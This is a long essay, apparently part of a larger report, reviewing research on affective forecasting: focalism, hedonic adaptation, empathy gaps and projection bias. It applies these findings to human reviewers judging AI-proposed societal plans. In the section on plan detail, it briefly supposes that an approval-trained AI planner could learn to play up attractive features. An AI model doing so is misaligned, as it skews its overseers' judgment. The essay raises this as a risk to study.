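Aknin, Norton and Dunn (2009), in *From wealth to well-being?*, looked beyond student samples, using two national surveys in which people reported their own happiness and predicted how happy they or others would be at different incomes. The predictions were fairly accurate for higher incomes, but people greatly underestimated happiness at low incomes. Focalism may be part of the reason, because a question that mentions only income encourages people to think about little else, though the surveys did not test for this.

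### Football fans who filled in a diary first

If people exaggerate because they forget the rest of life, reminding them of it should make their forecasts less extreme. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 88 football fans at the University of Virginia and Virginia Tech, one to two months before the two teams played each other. About half, chosen at random, first filled in what looked like an unrelated questionnaire about a day shortly after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each of the 24 hours. All the fans then predicted how happy they would be in general after a win and after a loss.

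Fans who had filled in the diary expected the game to affect their happiness less over the next three days, and expected to think about it less. The diary did not significantly change their predictions for the day of the game, which makes sense because fans probably do think about football that day.

To find out whether the more moderate predictions were also more accurate, the researchers followed 263 other fans through several weeks of a later season. By the Monday or Tuesday after a game, the fans were no happier if their team had won than if it had lost. Some also listed their thoughts from that day, and only 3 of the 283 thoughts listed after game weekends were about the game.

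Another experiment measured predictions and later feelings in the same 27 people. Fans who had not filled in a diary predicted that they would be 1.43 points above their usual happiness on a nine-point scale, but the day after Virginia won the game they were 0.14 points below it. Those who had filled one in predicted 0.08 points above and were 0.54 below. The diary clearly made predictions more moderate, but the direct test of whether it also reduced the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), which is unsurprising with so few people.

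When 73 students were asked to imagine an accident that killed several astronauts, a diary containing only neutral activities such as cooking made their predictions less extreme about as well as one that included pleasant and unpleasant activities. Apparently it is enough for people to realise that they will be busy, and the diary need not remind them of other feelings, such as the tedium of studying, that would offset the joy of a win. In a further experiment, students imagined the United States winning a war. The diary asked only about a typical weekday, so that students would be less likely to connect the two questionnaires, and it still halved the predicted rise in happiness, from 2.16 points to 1.08. None of the students who filled in the diary guessed its purpose.

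One might object that the fans had understood the question differently. Perhaps they predicted how happy they would be when thinking about the game, and later reported how happy they were in general. Wilson and colleagues therefore asked 15 students to predict how often they would be in good and bad moods after another Virginia win. These students still expected more good moods and fewer bad ones than they later reported. (How much the wording of such questions inflates forecasting errors in general is a separate dispute.)

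These experiments are the best evidence that focalism causes exaggerated forecasts, because people were randomly assigned to groups and the diary was the only planned difference between the groups. But the diary makes people predict smaller effects whether or not the real effect is small. A football game barely affects anyone's happiness by Monday, so the smaller predictions were more accurate. If an event did change people's happiness for years, the same exercise could make their predictions less accurate. Wilson and colleagues also doubt that it would much improve predictions about major events, such as winning the lottery or becoming paralysed. These experiments didn't test whether similar exercises help people judge illness and disability.

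### Judging paraplegic people and future generations

Schkade and Kahneman also looked at how people judge lives they know little about. They asked 119 students how often paraplegic people would be in good and bad moods, and whether the students had ever known a paraplegic person. Students who had never known one thought bad moods were more common, by 43 percent to 32. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were more common, by 53 percent to 20.

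Focalism would explain the difference by the fact that a friend sees a paraplegic person cook, complain about work and watch television, whereas a stranger knows only about the disability. Alternatively, a friend may be reluctant to describe someone close as miserable, or may mostly see them in company, when their mood is better. The survey did not measure the moods of any paraplegic people, so it shows that people who know a paraplegic person tend to have a less gloomy view, but it does not by itself show that this view is correct.

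In a related study, Loewenstein and Frederick asked one group to predict how various personal and environmental changes would affect their well-being over the next ten years, and another group to judge how similar changes had affected theirs over the past ten. The first group predicted much larger effects than the second group reported. Living through a change seems to give people a sense of how little else it altered, but nobody judging a newly planned society has lived in it.

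Schkade and Kahneman originally wanted to know how accurately people could predict the effect of a change in climate on the well-being of future generations, since such beliefs may influence how urgent global warming seems and what people are willing to do about it. From their results, they suspect that people will exaggerate this effect because future generations will adapt more than people expect.

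The California data support this only for changes in everyday weather. Students in Ohio have colder winters than students in Los Angeles, but they have not lost their homes to a flood or their income to a drought. Such losses would affect what students rated most important, such as money and safety. Schkade and Kahneman add in a footnote that the illusion is less severe when people focus on something that really is important. Even if people exaggerate how unhappy climate change would make them, that would not settle what to do about it, because it also kills people and damages property.

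### When a plan lists what is new

A planner that describes a new society will mostly describe what is different about it, and will probably leave out that people there still catch colds, tease their brothers and look for their keys. Suppose a plan has every household eat dinner in a neighbourhood canteen. The reviewer imagines the noise, the queues and the lack of privacy, and concludes that she would hate to live there. But a resident who has eaten there for a year is probably thinking about something else at dinner, such as her daughter's exam. She may still dislike the noise, as Midwesterners dislike their winters, without being any less satisfied with her life.

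The same error can make a plan look too good. If the canteen is beautiful and the food is excellent, the reviewer may approve a plan that also moves people slightly further from their friends. The plan might mention the longer distance in half a sentence, and it would be as easy to overlook as the social differences between dormitories. In davidad's design, the stakeholders compare the proposed policy with the world without it, which will naturally draw their attention to whatever differs. (Such comparisons can also cause distinction bias, a separate error.)

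The level of detail in a plan matters as well. Schkade and Kahneman relate the focusing illusion to an older finding about lists of possible causes, such as reasons why a car might not start. People give a cause more weight when the list names it than when it falls under "other causes". In a plan, most of everyday life falls under "other". Three pages about canteens could therefore make canteens seem more important than one paragraph would, even if both descriptions were accurate. Schkade and Kahneman warn that politicians can exploit the illusion by announcing small initiatives with fanfare. A planner trained to win approval could learn to do the same with its most attractive new features, without anyone intending it.

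Focalism is probably also worse for the distant future, according to Wilson and colleagues. They cite an experiment by Liberman and Trope in which people estimated how many hours they would spend on various activities. People took more account of how busy they would be when estimating for the coming week than for a week a year away. It should be even harder to imagine the ordinary days in a society planned for decades from now.

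These studies fit a reviewer's task best when a plan changes one or two things and leaves the rest of life alone. The students in California and the Midwest all had lectures, friends and exams, and the football fans knew what their Mondays would be like. A plan that changed work, family and government together would leave much less of the old life in the background. The reviewer would be focusing on things that do matter, so she might exaggerate less. But she could not use the fans' exercise to correct herself, because she would not know how to fill in the 24 hours. The planner could describe an ordinary Tuesday for her, but she would be relying on the system that proposed the plan to tell her what else its residents would have on their minds.

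## Dialysis patients and other changed lives: how far people adapt

Strangers think paraplegic people are in bad moods more often than their friends think they are, but Schkade and Kahneman never measured how paraplegic people feel. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) measured the moods of people whose kidneys have failed, another group whose lives look grim from outside. Most of these patients spend about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filters their blood. They also have to keep to a strict diet. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

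Riis and colleagues wanted to know whether healthy people or patients were wrong about how happy patients are. Healthy people might fail to foresee how well patients adapt. Patients might exaggerate how well they are doing, perhaps to avoid seeming like complainers or because they remember their good moments better than their bad ones. Or healthy people might remember their own lives as gloomier than they were, and so underestimate how happy everyone is.

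### A week of prompts

The researchers compared 49 dialysis patients with 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random moments, in most cases once every 90 minutes, and asked them to rate how they had felt just before the beep, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Each person gave about 40 ratings.

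Before and after the week, the participants also estimated how much time they spent at each level of mood. At the end, they all read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their mood would be if they lived that life. Most of the healthy people had to imagine at least a year on dialysis, so they had no reason to picture only the first weeks. The patients also estimated what their mood would be if they had never had kidney disease.

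| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for a typical week, made beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Memory of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in measured mood was not significant (p = 0.16). Patients' estimates and memories of their moods were about the same as their measured moods, which suggests they were not exaggerating how good they felt. Healthy people underrated their own moods by 0.16 points beforehand and 0.23 afterwards, but their predictions for dialysis differed from what patients reported by 1.08 points, so most of the error must lie in the prediction. Patients rated the description about the same as their own typical week, so it was not unfairly bleak.

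Riis and colleagues attribute the prediction to a failure to foresee adaptation. They cite two earlier studies that make focalism a less plausible explanation in the case of illness. Even the patients seem to have missed their own adaptation, since they thought they would have been half a point happier without the disease, and happier than the healthy people actually were. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the joy of getting well and mistake it for the everyday mood of a healthy person.

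With only 49 pairs, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 points but could easily have missed a smaller one. Its figures are compatible with patients being anywhere from slightly happier than healthy people to about 0.3 points less happy. Even a gap of 0.3 points is far smaller than the healthy people predicted.

Recruitment is a bigger worry, because only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part and barely half of those ended up in the comparison. The researchers therefore gave a short questionnaire to most of the patients who had declined, and those who answered rated their usual mood at 0.74, much like the participants. This is reassuring, but the researchers could not survey patients who had died or become too ill for dialysis. They also excluded people who had dementia or were blind or deaf. The healthy participants, who had answered a newspaper advertisement,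 may not have been typical either.

Nobody measured the patients' moods before they fell ill, so the study does not directly show that they adapted. It has also had little replication. Henry and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Renal Care*, knew of only one other study that had prompted dialysis patients for reports throughout the day, which was mainly about tiredness and sleepiness.

### Lottery winners, then and later

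Many people believe that humans get used to almost anything, which goes much further than the dialysis study. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter on subjective well-being, says this was also the dominant view among researchers for decades. The idea became known as the hedonic treadmill, because people stay in the same place however fast they run after happiness.

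The most famous evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, who interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22. The study is usually retold as showing that neither winning the lottery nor being paralysed changed how happy people were. The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident*, for example, cites it as showing that a lottery can't buy happiness.

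The actual averages, on a scale from 0 to 5, were 4.00 for the winners, 3.82 for the comparison group and 2.96 for the accident victims. The economists Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that the accident victims were significantly less happy than the comparison group. The victims' average was above the middle of the scale, which surprised Brickman and his colleagues and may have started the legend. But a typical member of the comparison group was happier than about 78 percent of the accident victims.

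The 22 winners were slightly happier than the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to show that money makes no difference. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) recalculated the result in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, and their figures imply that the study could not have ruled out a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations.

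Lindqvist and colleagues also ran a much larger study of their own. They surveyed about 3,300 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw, in a letter that did not mention lotteries. They compared only players who had the same chance of winning, such as people of the same age and sex who held the same number of tickets, so chance alone decided who got more money, much as in an experiment.

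A lottery prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations (p = 0.009), or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This small gain did not fade, and was 0.058 standard deviations among players surveyed at least 11 years after the draw. The estimated gains in happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller and not statistically significant. Winners were mainly more satisfied with their finances, which seems to explain most of the rise in their overall life satisfaction.

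Nobody in the survey had won within the past five years, so some early delight may have worn off by then. The study rules out complete adaptation, but it does not show whether people expect too much from a lottery win, because the players made no predictions.

### Following people into disability

To observe adaptation, researchers need to know how people felt before their lives changed. Large household surveys provide this information because they interview the same people every year, and some of them become disabled between interviews.

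The psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys. In the German one, he followed 679 people for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. In the British one, he followed 272 people for a shorter time. Their well-being fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the survey and the severity of the disability, and then recovered little.

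Oswald and Powdthavee used the same British survey and found more recovery. All the disabled people in their analysis were too ill or disabled to work. They classed people as moderately disabled if they could still climb stairs, dress, do housework and walk for ten minutes, and as severely disabled if they could not do one or more of these. Among 61 people they followed for five years, life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7 averaged 4.8 the year before disability, 3.7 in the first year of it and 4.1 two years later.

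Their main estimates come from a larger sample. Leaving out income, age and other controls, the model is

life satisfaction = α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P)

where D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 otherwise, and P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. For someone newly disabled, P is 0 and the effect is α₁. For someone disabled throughout those three years, P is 1 and the effect is α₁ + α₂ + α₃. If people adapt, the second effect is smaller than the first.

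For moderate disability, the loss shrank from 0.41 points to 0.20, so people recovered about half of what they had lost. For severe disability, it shrank from 0.60 to 0.41, so they recovered about a third.

These figures depend on using a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with themselves at other times. The recovery vanished when Oswald and Powdthavee used a random-effects model, which also draws on differences between people. One likely reason is that people who stay disabled for years were less satisfied than others even before they became disabled. In a random-effects model, that earlier difference can look like a lasting effect of the disability.

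Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that Lucas found so little adaptation because his method was closer to random effects, but they say they could not fully resolve the disagreement. Their own estimate of recovery from severe disability also varied considerably with the sample, rising from a third to more than 60 percent when they used only people who had taken part in every wave. Other researchers later used fixed effects to study German men of working age and found that life satisfaction recovered completely within five years, although satisfaction with health did not.

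Part of the disagreement may come from grouping very different disabilities together. *The Dynamic Effect of Disability*, based on an Australian survey from 2001 to 2013, separates them by how long they last. People whose disability lasted for only one period recovered quickly and completely. Those with a severe disability that lasted three years or more showed little recovery even after ten years. The first group no longer had the disability, so their recovery is little evidence of adaptation.

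People also differ in how well they adapt. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* reports on 307 people who became disabled during a four-year study. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied with life than moderately disagreeable ones. An average can therefore describe few of the people it covers. In the German survey, marriage made little lasting difference to average life satisfaction, but Lucas calculated that about a third of people moved up or down by more than a point on an 11-point scale.

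### Losing a job and staying out of work

People seem to adapt least to unemployment, even though it need not involve injury or illness. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and his colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. People who lost their jobs became much less satisfied with their lives and then partly recovered, but on average they did not return to their old level even after finding work again. Those who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly when it happened again.

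In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) used 20 years of the German survey to compare how people adapted to six events. They estimated life satisfaction separately for each of the first few years after an event, and for five years or more afterwards. They could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or being laid off, but men who stayed unemployed hardly adapted.

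The results for layoffs and unemployment are consistent. Many people who are laid off soon find another job, whereas the long-term unemployed in this analysis had been out of work at every yearly interview, so they were still living with the problem.

The study failed to reject complete adaptation, which is weaker than showing it, especially for widowed men, of whom there were only 123. Lucas co-wrote this study, but his other work suggests that people adapt less well to some of the same events. *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of that work, reports that people get used to marriage within about two years, while divorce, unemployment and disability have lasting effects. Widowed people came close to their earlier satisfaction, but it took them about seven years.

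The finding on unemployment has also been challenged. Isaac Galatzer-Levy and his colleagues reanalysed the German data with a different statistical model and concluded that the vast majority of people eventually became as satisfied as they had been before losing their jobs, as Live Science's *Unemployment Has Little Long-Term Effect on Mental Health* reports. Both results could be right, because if most people recover and a minority do very badly, the average stays below where it started.

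Lost income explains only part of the harm of unemployment. According to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*, the other harms are larger, and a main one is failing to meet the social norm that people should work. Friehe and Pfeifer (2025), in *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness*, attribute a substantial part of the loss in life satisfaction to loneliness.

People's prospects also affect how well they adapt. In *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* (2024), Lawes and colleagues found that unemployment especially lowered the life satisfaction of people who saw little chance of finding a new job, whereas people's ability to cope made hardly any difference. Hope seems to have helped the unemployed, though it may have made it harder for the colostomy patients who were waiting for a reversal to adapt.

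Most of this research measures life satisfaction rather than day-to-day feelings. *The Emotional Timeline of Unemployment* looked at both in the German survey. Life satisfaction did not recover while people remained unemployed. People also felt sad and anxious more often, and happy less often, when they became unemployed. Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets*, describe the evidence on such feelings as scarce.

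### Do patients use the scale differently?

Illness might lower a dialysis patient's standards, so that she calls an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Her ratings would then recover even if her feelings did not. If patients generally rated their feelings this way, the healthy people in the study by Riis and colleagues might have been nearer the truth than their score of −0.38 suggests.

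One of the study's results fits this objection well. Patients rated a life without kidney disease at 1.16, but healthy people living such a life rated it at 0.83. Riis and colleagues take the gap as a sign that patients do not realise how far they have adapted. The gap would also appear if patients rated everything more generously, including the healthy life they remembered. On that reading, patients were about half a point worse off than they would have been in good health. Even so, healthy people overestimated the loss, predicting about one point.

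Riis and colleagues doubt that patients use the scale differently, and cite two tests by members of their group. If vague labels such as "very pleasant" caused the gap between patients and healthy people, it should shrink when a scale defines its points more clearly, but in one study it grew. In the other, the gap remained on scales that people cannot recalibrate in this way. These are fairly strong reasons to think that healthy people misjudge illness. However, the first test used judgements of quality of life rather than moods reported through the day, so we cannot tell from it how much of the similarity in measured mood was real.

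Oswald and Powdthavee answer the same objection by pointing out that long-disabled people still report lower satisfaction, which they would not do if they had completely rescaled their answers. But partial rescaling could still explain some of the recovery. They also found a recovery using a questionnaire on psychological distress. This evidence is weaker than it might be, because the questionnaire asks people to compare their recent state with how they usually are, and their idea of "usual" may have changed after several years of disability.

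The objection is much weaker against findings that people do not adapt, such as the lasting effects of unemployment and lottery wins. If unemployed people lowered their standards, their ratings would rise, and the survey would understate how bad they felt. Lottery winners who came to expect more from life would give lower ratings, which would hide part of their gain.

Lindqvist and colleagues also considered that a step from 2 to 3 on a satisfaction scale may not be worth the same as a step from 8 to 9. Changing the values of the steps can change which group looks better off. To make the effect of a lottery win on life satisfaction disappear, they needed a scale that few people would accept, with the difference between the least satisfied 0.1 percent and the least satisfied 1 percent more than 100 times as large as the difference between the 10th percentile and the very top.

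### Changes that fade and changes that last

Researchers no longer expect people to return to the same level of happiness whatever happens. Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, combined studies covering 65,911 people and eight events in family and working life. The effects varied considerably between events, and were generally stronger and more consistent for life satisfaction than for feelings. Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing*, a summary of the 2026 chapter, likewise concludes that people adapt to some changes but not all. Changes are more likely to have lasting effects if they alter important goals, daily experience, relationships, income, status or health. Gains can also fade because people come to want more, for example after getting used to better housing.

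In *Hedonic adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) reviewed how people adapt to circumstances ranging from noise and imprisonment to cosmetic surgery. They suggested that people may adapt better to a single event or a stable condition than to one that keeps changing or getting worse. Widowhood and dialysis fit that idea reasonably well. Severe disability fits only if it often gets worse, and unemployment is harder to place because it can be quite stable. People may instead struggle to adapt to unemployment because it brings the same troubles every week, such as empty days and awkward questions from relatives.

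On this evidence, people mostly get used to marriage and, over several years, to widowhood. Dialysis patients' everyday moods come close to those of healthy people. People adapt partly to moderate disability and much less to severe, long-lasting disability. Long unemployment lowers average life satisfaction for as long as it lasts, and the small gain from a lottery prize persists for more than a decade. The evidence on divorce is mixed.

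A reviewer of a planned society could assume too little adaptation or too much. Suppose the plan imposed a hardship that affected people as severe disability did in Oswald and Powdthavee's main estimates, with a loss of 0.6 points at first and 0.4 after three years. A reviewer who assumed no adaptation would overestimate the later loss by 0.2 points, while one who assumed full adaptation would underestimate it by 0.4. For a hardship like moderate disability, the two errors would be equal.

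These averages are of little use unless there is reason to think that the planned change resembles the one studied. The German surveys found lasting unhappiness among unemployed people, but a plan that abolished paid work might not have the same effect. Much of the harm of unemployment seems to come from breaking a norm that other people keep, and from being alone while they are at work. If nobody had a job, both harms might largely disappear, or loneliness might spread to people who now meet their friends at work. A reviewer cannot learn which from these surveys, because most of the unemployed people's neighbours still had jobs.

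## Interrogation methods and winter coats: judging a state one is not in

Healthy people think life on dialysis feels much worse than it does to patients. But comfortable people can also make the opposite mistake and expect pain, hunger, fear or loneliness to be milder than it is. This is an empathy gap, and it matters for policy because people are usually warm, rested and well fed when they write policies.

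### Deciding what counts as torture

Laws against torture mostly define it by how severe the pain is, so anyone who applies them has to estimate the pain. In *What Constitutes Torture?*, Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) tested in four experiments whether that estimate depends on how the person judging feels. Participants read about an interrogation method and judged how painful and how ethical it was. Some felt a mild version of the same pain while they answered: social exclusion for solitary confinement, tiredness for sleep deprivation, and cold for exposure to low temperatures.

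*Changing Places*, a review of research on empathy gaps (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013), reports that for all three interrogation methods, people who felt a little of the pain were more likely to call the method torture and say the authorities should forbid it.

The effect wore off quickly. In an experiment on cold, some participants held an arm in ice water but gave their judgements about ten minutes after taking it out. They judged much like people who had not felt the cold. An official who tried a method on herself in the morning might therefore judge it no better that afternoon than if she had never tried it.

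The difference between the groups could mean that people in pain exaggerate it or that comfortable people underestimate it. The researchers concluded from the fourth experiment that comfortable people underestimate it. But nobody in these experiments went through a real interrogation, so the results do not show how far anyone's estimate was from the pain of several nights without sleep. A participant shivering while answering questions about cold cells may also guess what the experimenters hope to find.

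In a law article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein argue that governments define torture too narrowly because the people who evaluate interrogation methods are comfortable while evaluating them. That is plausible, but officials may have other reasons for wanting a narrow definition, and the experiments cannot show how much of the law comes from an empathy gap.

### Being left out of a game

Nordgren also studied social pain, such as the pain of rejection, with Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes their five experiments, in which people played a computer game of catch with two other players, who were really part of the program. Some participants received a third of the throws and others only a tenth.

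In the first experiment, participants then rated how unpleasant various events would be. The excluded players gave worse ratings than the others to not being invited to a party and being turned down for a date, but not to events involving fear, anger or disappointment. In the second experiment, some people played a normal game and then heard that they had scored below average on a test of memory and intelligence. The bad news did not make them rate exclusion as more painful, so a bad mood alone does not explain the first result.

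The third experiment provides more direct evidence of underestimation, because the researchers could compare observers' estimates with the players' own ratings. One person played the game and was left out while another watched. Observers who thought they were on a different team underestimated how much being left out hurt, but the estimates of those on the same team did not differ significantly from the players' ratings.

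A week after the game, players who had received few throws remembered their mood as better than they had rated it at the time, while the other players remembered theirs accurately. Someone who has been through an experience may therefore be a poor guide to how bad it was.

For the last experiment, the researchers recruited middle-school teachers, who have to decide what to do about bullying. After playing the computer game for a few minutes, the teachers read about a boy called Roger who bullied a girl called Anna. Those who had been excluded from the game rated the bullying as more painful for Anna than the other teachers did. They also wanted a harsher punishment for Roger and more support for Anna.

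### Thirst, stage fright and coffee mugs

Researchers call a calm or comfortable state "cold" and an emotional or uncomfortable one "hot". In a cold-to-hot empathy gap, someone who has just eaten underestimates how hard it will be to resist food later. In a hot-to-cold gap, someone who is hungry overestimates how tempting a cake will be after a large meal. Van Boven and colleagues write that hot-to-cold gaps have been demonstrated less often, perhaps because cold-to-hot gaps are more relevant to practical problems such as addiction.

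The same gaps affect judgements about other people. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked visitors to a campus gym to imagine three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57 percent thought that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Among those who had just exercised, and were therefore thirsty, 88 percent thought so. Their predictions for themselves rose in the same way, from 61 to 92 percent, and statistically accounted for the change in their predictions for the hikers. People apparently first ask how they would feel in the hikers' place and then adjust the answer for any differences between them. (Nobody measured how real lost hikers felt, so the study does not show which visitors were right.)

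O'Brien and Ellsworth later found a similar effect using salty snacks to make participants thirsty, but mainly when the hikers shared the participants' politics. With shared politics, 71 percent of thirsty participants thought that thirst would bother the hikers most, compared with 20 percent of those who had drunk water. For hikers with opposing politics, the figures were 37 and 25 percent. Thirsty participants judged these hikers almost as the other participants did, so being thirsty may not help much in judging people who seem different.

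People also underestimate the fear of embarrassment when they aren't facing it. In one experiment, some participants had a real chance to earn money by dancing to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience, while others in the room only imagined the choice. Those facing a real performance wanted an average of $53 to dance, and those imagining it thought they would want $21. When the second group estimated what someone who really faced the choice would want, they guessed $13 on average.

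People usually value an object more once they own it, partly because they dislike losing it. In one study, students who had received a coffee mug wanted an average of $6.37 for it, while students without one would pay only $1.85. The researchers paid each group for accurate predictions of the other's price. Owners thought buyers would pay $3.93, and buyers thought owners would ask for $4.39. Each group expected the other to value the mug differently but underestimated the difference.

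### A formula for projection bias

Economists have a model of this pattern, in which people foresee the direction of a change in their tastes but underestimate its size. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, call the error projection bias. They write u(c, s) for the utility that a person in state s gets from an experience c. If the person is now in state s′ and will be in state s, the predicted utility is

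predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′)

where a lies between 0 and 1. If a is 0, the prediction is correct. If a is 1, people expect to feel about the experience exactly as they would feel about it now.

Suppose a plan sends some residents to work alone at a remote weather station for a year. For a resident who has become lonely, an evening at the station has a utility of −8, where 0 is neutral. For the reviewer, who has seen friends all week, an evening alone would be only slightly unpleasant, at −2. If a is 0.5, she predicts

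0.5 × (−8) + 0.5 × (−2) = −5

She realises the evening will be worse for the resident than for her, but still underestimates how bad it will be by 3 points. If she rejects any posting worse than −6, she will wrongly approve this one.

A reviewer who knew her own a could work backwards from her prediction to the true value. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*, Bushong (2025) points out that the model assumes people are unaware of the bias, since otherwise they would correct for it. Even a reviewer who had read about projection bias would struggle to correct for it without knowing a, because a prediction of −5 implies a true value of about −6.3 if a is 0.3 but −12 if a is 0.7. Loewenstein and colleagues also warn that the formula is too simple as a general definition, because it requires people to be equally bad at predicting states as different as thirst and cocaine addiction.

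In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam chose a snack to receive a week later. The researchers approached them either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and told them the snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

| When choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
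| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Loewenstein and colleagues assume that employees who would be in the same state both times showed their true preferences. On that assumption, hunger raises the share choosing an unhealthy snack by 52 points, from 26 to 78 percent. Employees who were full but expected to be hungry allowed for only 30 of those points, although they had been hungry thousands of times.

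In this model, a person's state can also include how used they are to an experience, so healthy people may partly imagine dialysis as it would feel to someone new to it. Projection bias can therefore make a hardship look worse than it is if people will adapt to it, or milder if their future state will make it hurt more. Noise may be an exception, because people seem to expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

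### Coats ordered on cold days

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested the model with about two million orders for cold-weather clothing. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much she will want it on an ordinary day, and return it when it arrives. If customers predicted correctly, cold weather on the day of the order would not increase returns. It might even reduce them, because a cold day is often followed by more cold days, when a coat is useful.

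Customers were indeed 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. The effect is small. If customers normally returned 15 of every 100 coats, a 30°F drop would raise that to between 15 and 16. The researchers estimated a at about 0.5, so customers' predictions were roughly halfway between what they wanted when they ordered and what they would want later.

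The clothing orders are valuable evidence because people were spending their own money and did not know anyone was studying them. But there are other possible explanations. Cold weather may attract less committed customers, who return more of what they buy. Customers may also have predicted their tastes correctly but expected too cold a winter. *Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* reports that the weather on the day of purchase strongly influenced customers buying advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, even though reliable forecasts for the day of the film were available. This fits projection bias, but people may also expect good weather to continue, or think more about the film when the sun is out.

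### Evidence from other teams

Other work on pain and moral judgement has had mixed results. In *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (2015), students in pain from ice rated themselves as more empathetic and judged more sympathetically. *The Role of Temperature in Moral Decision-Making* (2021) reports a failure to replicate an earlier experiment in which wearing a scarf with frozen packs had affected people's moral judgements. Participants felt cold, and their bodies measurably cooled, but their judgements did not change.

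The failure is a reason to distrust broad claims that feeling cold alters people's morals. It is weaker evidence against the interrogation experiments, in which people judged the same discomfort they were feeling. Players excluded from the game of catch became more sensitive only to exclusion, so there is little reason to expect a cold scarf to affect judgements about anything other than cold.

### What a comfortable reviewer would miss

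The impact bias makes people overestimate feelings, but an empathy gap often makes them underestimate suffering. The Happier Lives Institute suggests that people may neglect drug addiction, for example, because craving and withdrawal are hard to imagine. A reviewer reading a plan in a quiet office would find several other states hard to imagine too.

None of these experiments dealt with boredom, but a busy reviewer could easily envy residents who have little to do. If the plan separates people from their friends, she may judge their loneliness as the included teachers judged Anna's pain. She might also expect too much courage of them. If a plan depended on residents objecting to abuses at public meetings, they would have to do something much harder than it seems to someone reading the plan. The women who expected to refuse harassing interview questions, and then answered them, made a similar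 mistake about fear.

In studies that Van Boven and colleagues describe, smokers who were not craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one later, and heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose valued a future extra dose less than those about to receive theirs. A reviewer who has never been addicted may therefore expect people to manage without a drug and approve a sudden ban on it. She may then blame them when they fail. In another study, people who were not hungry judged impulsive eating more harshly than hungry people did.

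Not having to live under the plan also affects the reviewer's judgment. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, by Kang and Camerer (2013), compared real and hypothetical choices about avoiding unpleasant food. People were willing to pay more to avoid the food when they might really have to eat it.

Reviewers could experience some of the discomfort before they decide. The ice-water result suggests they would have to decide while they still felt it, and the experiment with the thirsty students suggests they might not apply the lesson to residents unlike themselves. A short experience can also mislead people about a lasting condition. Van Boven and colleagues report that people who simulated blindness felt more sympathy for blind people but thought them less competent, because the simulation had shown them only what it is like to become blind.

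Practice with one case may not improve judgments of another. In another experiment with mugs and trinkets, participants acting as buyers' agents learned over four rounds to offer owners more. When the object changed, their first offers were too low again. A reviewer who learned from one plan that she had underestimated how bad isolation is might likewise underestimate drug withdrawal in another plan.

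Loewenstein prefers deliberate overcorrection. In a press release from the Association for Psychological Science, he recommends defining torture "very liberally, very inclusively" and relying on intellect rather than empathy. This is sensible for torture, because banning a few methods that are merely unpleasant does little harm. But a reviewer who assumed every hardship in a plan was worse than it looked would exaggerate the ones people adapt to.

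## Poem sales and chocolates: comparing options side by side

In Drexler's open agency model, AI systems produce a range of plans for people to choose from, so comparing plans is part of the design. Each resident, however, will live under only one plan. Psychologists call comparing options side by side joint evaluation, and judging or experiencing a single option separate evaluation. The two can lead to different judgments even when the reviewer is in the same physical and emotional state as the residents.

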